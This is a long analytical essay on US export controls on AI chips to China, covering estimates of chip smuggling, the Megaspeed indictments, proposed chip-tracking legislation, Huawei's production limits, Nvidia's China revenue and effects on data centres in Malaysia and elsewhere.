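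The lag between Chinese models and the leading ones doesn't show how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers, because that depends on how large the lag would have been with free access to chips. If Chinese models are eight months behind now and would otherwise have been two months behind, the controls have slowed their developers by six months. If the models would have been eight months behind anyway, the controls have not slowed their developers at all. A shrinking gap doesn't prove that the controls failed either, because the gap might have closed completely without them.

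Developers can fall behind even without export controls. Mistral, a French company, can buy Nvidia's chips freely, but its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while DeepSeek's R1 update from the same month scored about 142. Money is one likely reason others trail the Americans. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index.

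The public gap also depends on when American companies release their models. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months, the gap may look three months shorter though nothing has changed in China. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty, and thought that their longer safety testing could hide another month of their lead.

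Much of China's progress may depend on American progress. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and other American sources. If American sources account for a large share of this progress, a slowdown in the United States would slow Chinese models too. A short lag would then be weaker evidence that China could overtake the United States if it slowed down.

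The remote-access rule of November 2026 could provide better evidence. It affects Chinese developers who rent a lot of compute abroad much more than those who mostly own their chips. Researchers could compare how fast each group's models improved before and after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres must have licences. If the two groups had been improving at a similar pace and the heavy renters then fell behind, lost compute would be the most likely cause. A simultaneous crackdown on distillation should hurt developers in both groups, which would limit how much it distorts the comparison.

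To do this, researchers would need to know who rented what. BIS will learn some of it from licence applications but may not publish it. The developers' own records would be more useful, because they would show how long a company delayed experiments for lack of chips and which training runs it made smaller or cancelled. Liang's complaint is good evidence that DeepSeek wanted more chips, but not of how many months the shortage delayed the company.

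## Whether restricted chips reach Chinese firms anyway

Restricted Nvidia chips reach China, and since December 2026 even Nvidia's chief executive has said so. The number of chips is much less clear, partly because people count different things as leakage.

Smugglers break American law by buying servers for a permitted customer or country and then sending them to China without a licence. Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent any number of chips in a Malaysian data centre, and it can still rent smaller numbers. Since November 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary has needed a licence to buy chips for its own building in Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

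Only smuggling and unlicensed purchases are failures of enforcement, since the US government knew Chinese firms were renting access to chips and left it legal for years. Politicians tend not to make this distinction. At the December hearing, Tim Scott listed smuggling, third-country intermediaries and "remote access workarounds" as ways to evade or violate the controls, according to Hendrix.

### How much hardware gets through

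The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate extrapolates from known cases, and nobody knows what share of the smuggling those cases represent. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40%.

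In April 2026, Epoch AI published a higher estimate than CNAS's, with a range that starts at 290,000 (*Geopolitics of AI*). The estimate is based mainly on indictments and press reports, and covers only hardware that physically moved into China. Epoch AI notes that its median lies well within the CNAS confidence interval, so the two estimates don't really conflict.

Trade statistics can indicate smuggling even when no one is caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, which does not enforce American licences. Epoch AI calls the gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade data alone can't confirm smuggling.

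The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is roughly 1.1 million H100s. The firm says factories ship far more chips than it can find in data centres outside China. Much of its evidence is private, but it published some trade figures.

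The most striking of these is that China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. The two governments record different things, so this gap doesn't by itself show smuggling. If a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a distributor in Malaysia, who sells it on to a buyer in Shenzhen, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. Both records are correct, and the mismatch would be the same for an ordinary office server that needs no licence. The customs code covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge.

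Their case therefore depends on price. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and the average rose sharply in 2026. A server with eight high-end Nvidia chips costs about that much, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. This is fairly good evidence that many of the machines contained AI chips, but weaker evidence about which chips they contained or whether a licence covered them. The average would also be misleading if customs officers had counted whole racks as single units.

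The published figures also fall well short of the firm's total of 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 gigawatts, a fifth of the total. The rest could have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. The firm believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but it shares the details only with subscribers to its data service. The total may still be right, but outsiders can't check it, and a dramatic figure helps the firm sell subscriptions.

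| Source | What the estimate covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Hardware physically moved into China | Range starts at 290,000 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Unexplained server trade from Malaysia, 2024–25 | About $3.2 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues, public data | Suspicious server trade in 2026 | At least $11 billion |
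| Nanos and colleagues, all data | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts |
| ChinaTalk | All compute available to China, including rented and Chinese-made chips | 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million) |

The SemiAnalysis total is hard to reconcile with the last row. It would make smuggled chips about 40% of the compute China can use, whereas ChinaTalk attributes most of that compute to Chinese-made and rented chips. Both could be right if a lot of hardware arrived after ChinaTalk's count, or if the true total is near the top of its range. Several hundred thousand smuggled chips seems a reasonable estimate from the public evidence. A million is possible, but accepting that figure requires trusting SemiAnalysis's private data.

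Estimates of rented compute are less precise than estimates of smuggled compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the upper bound at 9 million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million sold from 2022 to 2025, by counting every chip in the world that anyone could rent. Chinese companies did not rent them all. The lower bound counts only deals that journalists have confirmed. Renting may well have supplied more compute than smuggling, but these bounds are too far apart to show it.

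### The Megaspeed case

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's AI chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he later said he had known since 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of the chips. It also reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025, about a month after his denial. The denial may have been literally true, since an investigation is not proof, but it was a confident claim to make when he knew a large customer was under investigation.

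Nvidia dropped Megaspeed because of blocked inspections. Nvidia's staff wanted to see servers still in their boxes, where they often sit for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. Huang told senators that "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Jensen Huang conceded at the hearing on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the culprit was a customer's customer's customer in the supply chain, and that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed itself had smuggled anything.

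Five days later, federal prosecutors alleged that Megaspeed had been involved in smuggling. In *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese executive, adding them to a case brought in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, and others. Prosecutors say that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, hid the real buyers behind companies he controlled, and helped arrange shipment to China. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that one recipient was allegedly a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that this appears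 to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Liaw is awaiting trial, and the charges do not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang. It is established only that Nvidia sold Megaspeed a large number of chips, could not inspect all of them, and stopped selling to it. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's sales ended. If the reports of Howard Lutnick's resistance are right, much of that delay came from a dispute inside the administration that more investigators would not have settled.

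### Proposed remedies

Sellers can check customers by asking who owns the buyer, what the chips are for and whether the buyer's data centre has enough electricity to run them. These checks catch careless smugglers but work badly against a front company with a plausible business and convincing paperwork. Nvidia also often sells to server makers that sell to somebody else, so it may not deal with the final buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025.

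Site visits help, but a determined buyer can fool an inspector. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes an indictment alleging that conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers in place of the ones they had shipped away.

**Location verification.** A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance is at most

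$$d = \frac{200\,t}{2} = 100\,t \text{ kilometres}$$

Suppose the trusted computer is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. A reply within 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence than a fast one because a bad connection also causes delay, so the operator would repeat the test from several places before accusing anyone.

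The test can't locate a chip that stays offline, although an expensive chip that never responds is suspicious. It can't check servers that are still in their boxes, and Nvidia's trouble with Megaspeed began with such servers. The test also doesn't identify who is renting the chips, so if a Chinese developer uses chips in Osaka, it will correctly show their location but not who is using them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond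 to requests for comment.

The **Chip Security Act** would make the Commerce Department require some such safeguard on exported chips within a year of becoming law. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 leaves the choice of safeguard to Commerce, so "periodic" audits of the buyer's site could be enough. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the alleged dummy servers suggest that auditors should also test the machines they count.

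Enforcement staff have to follow up when a chip does not respond to a check or a buyer turns an inspector away. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would lead to $12 million in federal spending from 2026 to 2031. SemiAnalysis's public figures imply that the suspicious chip trade exceeds $12 million about every ten hours. Exporters would do most of the work, but an office with that budget could investigate only a few of the alerts they send.

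Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report violations to BIS, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Rewards suit this kind of crime because a warehouse manager may quickly learn of a violation that an investigator would take much longer to uncover. Arrests are harder, and two of the three men named in the December announcement are fugitives.

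A cloud company might use BIS's earlier opinions on remote computing to challenge the November rule in court. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the rule a stronger legal basis.

Neither the Remote Access Security Act nor the Chip Security Act was law on 8 December 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Chip Security Act had cleared its House committee by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. Accounts of the bills' status are easy to misread because "passed" can refer to a committee, one chamber or both.

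On that day a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Chris McGuire told them it would also make Commerce require licences for remote access, and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. If he is right, the bill would stop a future Commerce Secretary from simply withdrawing the November rule's licence requirement. The House had not yet voted.

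### What the leakage shows

Supporters and critics of the controls agree that the leakage of restricted chips to Chinese firms is not trivial. CNAS concludes that it "significantly undermines" the controls and wants better enforcement, while Chatham House sees it as a reason to rely less on chip controls. Defenders of the controls reply that smuggled chips cost more, come without the manufacturer's support and expose sellers to prison, so Chinese companies get far fewer than they would if they could buy them freely.

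Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 if their share had been a fifth of the 20 million sold. Even SemiAnalysis's total, which probably includes chips that arrived in 2026, would replace little more than a quarter of those.

One can also put the leakage in months, with the same formula that turned a compute gap into a lag. If smuggled chips make up a share *s* of China's training compute and effective compute grows tenfold a year, stopping all smuggling would lengthen the lag by

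$$12 \times \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-s}}{\ln 10} \text{ months}$$

That is about two weeks at the CNAS median of 10%, and a little under three months at 40%, which is the top of the CNAS range and roughly what SemiAnalysis's total implies. Measured lags are mostly four to eight months, so smuggling on the largest scale proposed would matter a good deal but would not cancel the effect of a large compute gap.

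This arithmetic spreads the chips evenly across the country, which helps the defenders' case. It is much less useful for judging whether the controls keep chips from the Chinese military, because a weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, reports purchases by institutions that Washington had specifically tried to cut off. The controls have failed for that purpose wherever such a purchase went through.

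The November rule may also increase smuggling. A Chinese developer that could legally rent 5,000 chips had little reason to pay a smuggler for them. If it loses the rental in February 2027, it can use Huawei's chips, train smaller models or look for a smuggler. The price of smuggled servers in China will be a better measure of how well enforcement is working than the number of arrests.

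## Whether the controls build up rivals and weaken the exporters

A Chinese developer that loses its rented Nvidia chips in February 2027 may buy from Huawei instead. Critics of the controls think such switches speed up China's chip industry and leave American firms with less money for research. Either claim could be true without the other. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese chip designers have gained customers, but very little that lost sales have held back research at Nvidia, the company that has objected most strongly to the controls.

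### Why tool controls and chip controls pull in opposite directions

The United States restricts both AI chips and the machines that make them, and these restrictions have opposite effects on Huawei. Its manufacturer, SMIC, makes fewer good chips because it lacks the best machines, but Huawei has no trouble selling the chips it gets because Nvidia is out of the market.

Suppose Chinese companies want a million AI chips a year and would buy only 200,000 of them from Huawei if Nvidia could sell freely. If SMIC can make 300,000 for Huawei, shutting Nvidia out brings Huawei another 100,000 sales and lets it charge more. If better machines let SMIC make 900,000, Huawei would gain 700,000 sales instead.

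Chip controls therefore help Huawei most when controls on chipmaking tools are weak. This supports ITIF's preference for controlling tools, which some other critics of chip controls share, according to ICLE, a law and economics think tank. But it also supports the case for both kinds of control, because strict limits on tools cap what Huawei can gain from the limits on chips.

Some evidence supports Triolo's complaint that tool controls help Chinese toolmakers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that these firms had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, passing Beijing's target of 30%. Their share is 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip. CSIS thinks the gains probably come mostly from machines for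 older kinds of chips.

### How much China produces

Beijing wanted Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025 and put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the effort. They supplied about 30%, according to CSIS. That figure covers every sort of chip, including the simple ones in cars and washing machines, so it is a poor measure of China's progress in AI chips. The market research firm TrendForce expected the domestic share of AI chips to reach 50% in 2026.

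Market share is a poor measure of whether the controls build up rivals, because the Chinese share rises whenever Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei's Eric Xu as saying that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei needs few sales to do that in a year when Nvidia expects to sell China almost no data-centre chips.

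Production figures are more useful, though they are scarce and inconsistent. In mid-2025 Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. AI Frontiers reports that China legally imported about a million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024. The 2026 forecasts of about 4% of Nvidia's output are based on computing power, not the number of chips.

Lutnick's figure looks low compared with the satellite estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs. By his figure, that one site would have taken half a year's production. One explanation is that many of Huawei's chips were not made in China. Until 2024, a shell company working with Huawei illegally bought more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to AI Frontiers. If those were the processor dies used in the 910C, which contains two, they would be enough for about a million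 910Cs. Some of the apparent growth of China's chip industry may therefore come from a finite stockpile made in Taiwan.

Other Chinese designers are growing too. CSIS reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI chips, which Alibaba claims are comparable to Nvidia's H20, and that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 chips.

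CSIS concludes that the controls' main effect has been to speed up China's drive for self-reliance. Its best argument is that the controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to switch to Chinese chips. The Chinese government had pressed them to do so for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were better. After 2022, the companies also had to worry that Washington might cut them off.

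That is plausible, but Beijing also pushed harder to replace foreign chips in those years. In 2024, for example, it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Comparing the years before and after 2022 can't separate the effect of fear of American controls from the effect of Beijing's orders. Some of those orders were presumably a response to the controls, but Beijing might have issued others anyway.

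### The bottlenecks in lithography and memory

A chip plant prints circuits on silicon with light. ASML's best machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The older machines that SMIC can use rely on 193-nanometre light, which is too coarse to draw the finest lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a pattern into several exposures that have to line up almost perfectly. This works, but each extra step takes machine time and adds a chance of defects, so the same plant makes fewer good chips at a higher cost. CSIS says the controls have in effect kept China from producing chips beyond the generation called 7-nanometre.

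Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to CSIS, a team of former ASML engineers built it using parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. A prototype like this shows that China has people who understand the technology. But a factory needs many such machines running day and night, and a country that depends on second-hand parts can't easily build them.

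Huawei also hopes to avoid the problem by stacking circuits instead of shrinking them. It says this design, LogicFolding, will match TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 (Brookings, *Ball game's over*, 2026), though nobody can test that claim yet.

Memory may now be the tighter limit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a set of memory chips stacked in layers beside the processor. Huawei bought or smuggled most of its HBM from abroad in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by September Huawei had raised the price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Its rival Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%.

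In early December, Huawei went further and asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). The request is odd for a company that is supposed to be replacing Nvidia, and few customers can buy restricted memory more easily than Huawei can.

Huawei's researchers plan to present a home-made alternative at a chip conference in February 2027. Its connection to the processor is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4, the newest standard type. The bandwidth of a stack is

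$$\text{bandwidth} = \frac{\text{width in bits} \times \text{speed per wire}}{8}$$

Huawei can make up for slower memory with more wires. At 4 billion bits per second on each wire, 4,096 wires carry about 2,050 gigabytes per second. A stack with 2,048 wires would need twice the speed on each wire to match that.

The drawback is that Huawei bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them up, so it can't discard the faulty chips first. If 90% of the chips on each wafer worked, only 59% of the stacks would have five working layers (0.9<sup>5</sup>), unless Huawei could repair some of the faults. A conference paper won't show how many stacks the company can make.

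Huawei is held back by production, not chip design. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the company moved up the training version of the Ascend 960 by nine months in September 2026 and admitted at the same event that supply could not keep up with demand. The extra customers it gained from chip controls therefore mostly raise its prices for now. The profits can pay for research and new factories, but those factories will still need chipmaking machines.

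### What SMIC might have become

In AI Frontiers, Chris Miller considers what would have happened without export controls on chipmaking tools. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government, under American pressure, had not blocked the sale. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more, with the Chinese government paying for a rapid expansion. He argues that it would probably now be the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, well ahead of Samsung and Intel. Western companies would have expected a glut and invested less, as they have in older chips, where China could buy the tools it wanted. CXMT, China's leading memory company, would also be further along with HBM.

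I find no reason to doubt the direction of this.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and neither has come close to TSMC, so owning them isn't enough to make a company second in the world. Without the controls, Huawei could also have kept ordering its chips from TSMC, so it would have had less reason to use SMIC.

Miller's argument covers only chipmaking tools, so it isn't evidence that limits on finished chips slow Huawei down. He does point out that the tool controls benefit Nvidia by preserving demand for American chips, since SMIC can't make enough for Chinese companies. Nvidia says the chip controls are destroying that demand.

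### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

The best evidence that chip controls help Huawei comes from software. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips and said that Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model typically began its answer after 277 milliseconds, then wrote about 138 tokens per second.

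The quick start is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek had already processed most of the input and stored the results. The company didn't say what share of its traffic counts as "substantial", and the figures cover answering users, which is easier to move to new chips than training. The code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not tied itself to Huawei.

Even so, CUDA's lock-in was supposed to prevent this work. Anyone can now reuse DeepSeek's code, which makes it easier for the next company to switch to Huawei. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade in which Huawei supplies the chips that DeepSeek can't buy elsewhere and DeepSeek supplies the demanding models and engineering that Huawei lacks. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek's founder has complained for years about the bans on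 advanced chips, so his engineers probably wouldn't have put in this much effort if they could have bought all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's *Segment Information* breaks down its revenue by where its customers have their headquarters:

| Year ending | Change in the rules | Revenue from China | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | October 2023 rule, late in the year | $12.3 billion | 20% |
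| January 2025 | H20 still legal | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| January 2026 | H20 needs a licence from April 2025 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

These figures begin after the October 2022 rule and include gaming chips and other products. They leave out chips that a Singaporean or American company bought and rented to Chinese customers.

Nvidia's revenue from China doubled in the year after the 2023 rule. Worldwide demand for AI chips was soaring, and Nvidia had the H20 to sell, which earned it $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings. The April 2025 licence requirement hurt Nvidia much more. The company first estimated a charge of $5.5 billion and ended up taking one of $4.5 billion, according to longform.social, a blog that examined Nvidia's accounts.

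The United States then relaxed its controls twice, but this made almost no difference. In July 2025 it said it would license the H20, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the better H200. American officials eventually approved ten Chinese buyers, but by mid-May 2026 no H200s had been sold to them. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to try and develop their own".

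According to Brookings, Beijing refused partly because Chinese officials will accept weaker models for a few years if that gives them a strong chip industry later. They also expect Washington to stop the H200 after allowing it, as it did with the H20. If that is right, the repeated reversals cost Nvidia more than any single rule, and lifting the controls now would neither bring the sales back nor end Huawei's protection from competition, which Beijing now provides.

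The smuggling of several hundred thousand chips suggests that many Chinese companies still badly want Nvidia's products. Brookings therefore overstates its case when it says that Chinese companies don't need American chips and that evasion is marginal.

### Whether the lost sales have hurt research

Nvidia's research spending rose by 43% to $18.5 billion in the year to January 2026, according to longform.social, while its Chinese revenue fell by 21%. That comparison is a little unfair to the critics, because without the controls Chinese sales would probably have grown. Nvidia sold $196 billion of products elsewhere, so if China had kept its 19% share of Nvidia's sales, it would have brought in about $47 billion instead of $20 billion. Nvidia spent 8.6% of its revenue on research. At that rate, the missing $27 billion would have added $2.3 billion to its research spending, or about an eighth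 of what it actually spent.

Even that is probably too high, because Nvidia is not short of money for engineers. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than the whole year's missing revenue in this example.

Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. It expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China. Its commitments to buy from suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia evidently expects to sell all the chips its suppliers can make. If demand elsewhere collapsed, though, it would still owe its suppliers for chips it couldn't sell, and the loss of its Chinese customers would hurt it much more.

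Smaller companies have less of a cushion. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed paper that they revised in February 2025, studied American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no customer on the lists. The estimated effect is the difference between two changes:

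$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{affected}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

The study follows each firm from three years before a listing to three years after. Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison firms, and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. The suppliers also lost unlisted Chinese customers, apparently because the suppliers and their lawyers had become nervous. They did not find replacements in America or allied countries.

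Across 250 listings that affected 156 suppliers, the average supplier lost 2.5% of its market value within days, after adjusting for overall market movements. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

These are real losses, but they don't show that the suppliers innovated less. Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. They found no significant fall in capital spending, but that covers things like buildings and machines, while a chip designer's research spending goes largely to engineers' salaries. The 6.6% fall in employment would matter more if many of the lost jobs were in research, but the paper doesn't report whether they were. The company accounts it uses end in 2022, so it mostly covers older blacklistings, not the limits on AI chips.

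The same paper more directly supports the claim that the controls build up rivals. Chinese companies on the lists replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Suppliers from other countries also gained revenue. ASML, for example, kept selling advanced machines to Chinese firms for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

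### What would settle the dispute

To measure the effect on exporters, researchers could repeat the New York Fed study with data from 2022 to 2026 and add research spending and patents. Toolmakers and small chip designers would be the most interesting cases. Toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese plants were deliberately replacing American machines, and that this was greatly slowing their sales growth in China.

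The best test of whether the controls build up rivals is whether Huawei can win customers outside China, where Beijing can't tell companies what to buy. In June 2026, Huawei was considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). By September, it had shelved its plans to sell the chips worldwide. On 30 November, it began renting Ascend 950 clusters to foreign customers instead, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

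Renting out chips suits a company that has few of them, since it can keep them in China and reassign them to Chinese customers if it has to. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes one such cluster, which opened in a southern Chinese port city in November and cost a billion yuan. At 250,000 yuan per card, that would buy at most 4,000 cards, even if none of the money went to the building or other equipment.

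Huawei's sales to foreign customers who chose it because Washington refused them an Nvidia licence are evidence that the controls create business for Huawei, while its sales to customers who could buy Nvidia's chips freely are evidence that it has become a serious competitor. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil but not to Chile. If Huawei starts to win customers in Brazil but not in Chile, the licence requirement is the likely reason. If it wins them in both, Huawei's competitiveness is a bigger problem for Nvidia than export controls.

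## What the controls do to AI development in third countries

The November 2026 rule targets Chinese companies, but companies in Johor, Jakarta and São Paulo now have to wait for licences, replace tenants or reassure banks. Most of the damage so far is financial, such as stalled loans and undelivered servers. Local AI developers have been affected much less, partly because few of them were using the data centres that have lost business.

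### How a rule about China reaches a company in Johor

A "neocloud" is a company that borrows money to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. If one has borrowed $200 million at 8% and spent it on a building in Johor, every six months it waits for chips costs it $8 million in interest, with no income to cover it. It may not know how to start its application. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one executive complained to the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply.

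Losing Chinese tenants can harm a data centre company more than their share of its business suggests. Suppose they provide 45% of its rental income and loan repayments take 60%. If they leave, the remaining 55% doesn't cover the repayments, let alone the electricity. A bank can calculate this in advance, so it may refuse to lend even to a project whose customers are mostly not Chinese.

Checking customers also costs money. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres in Singapore will have to audit the direct and indirect ownership of their clients. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose their end users, though Nvidia already asks its cloud partners for some customer information and caps their Chinese business at 49%. A lawyer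 charges about the same to trace the owners of a small customer as of a large one, so the cost burdens small operators most.

Lenders can pull back even if a company has done nothing wrong. A Malaysian investment banker told Teoh that once the United States opens a probe, "no lender will touch you".

The controls also put pressure on governments. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* describes South-East Asian countries' dilemma over whether to align their technology with the United States or China. A minister who wants quick American licences has a reason to keep Huawei out of the national cloud, even if Huawei makes the better offer.

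### What Malaysia's investment figures mean

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried. Reuters gave no source for that figure. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority's own numbers are easier to interpret. It approved RM1.25 billion of data centre investment in 2021, 0.4% of all approved investment, and RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9%. By the end of September the 2026 total for data centres and cloud computing was RM123.5 billion across 86 projects, Mustaffa reports. That is about US$30 billion. (The "$38.9 billion" in his article is in Singapore dollars.)

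These figures are for approvals, and a company may spend the approved money over many years or not at all. Going by these figures, approvals fell from almost RM48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year to under RM28 billion in the third quarter. One very large project can distort a single quarter, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same things. Still, the slowdown came before the November rule, so the rule would not be the only cause of a weak end to 2026. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

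Most of the data-centre capacity planned in Malaysia has not been built yet. The country's trade minister counts 117 data centres with a maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts, but that includes approved projects that are unfinished. The industry puts existing capacity at 1,400 megawatts, about 6% of that figure.

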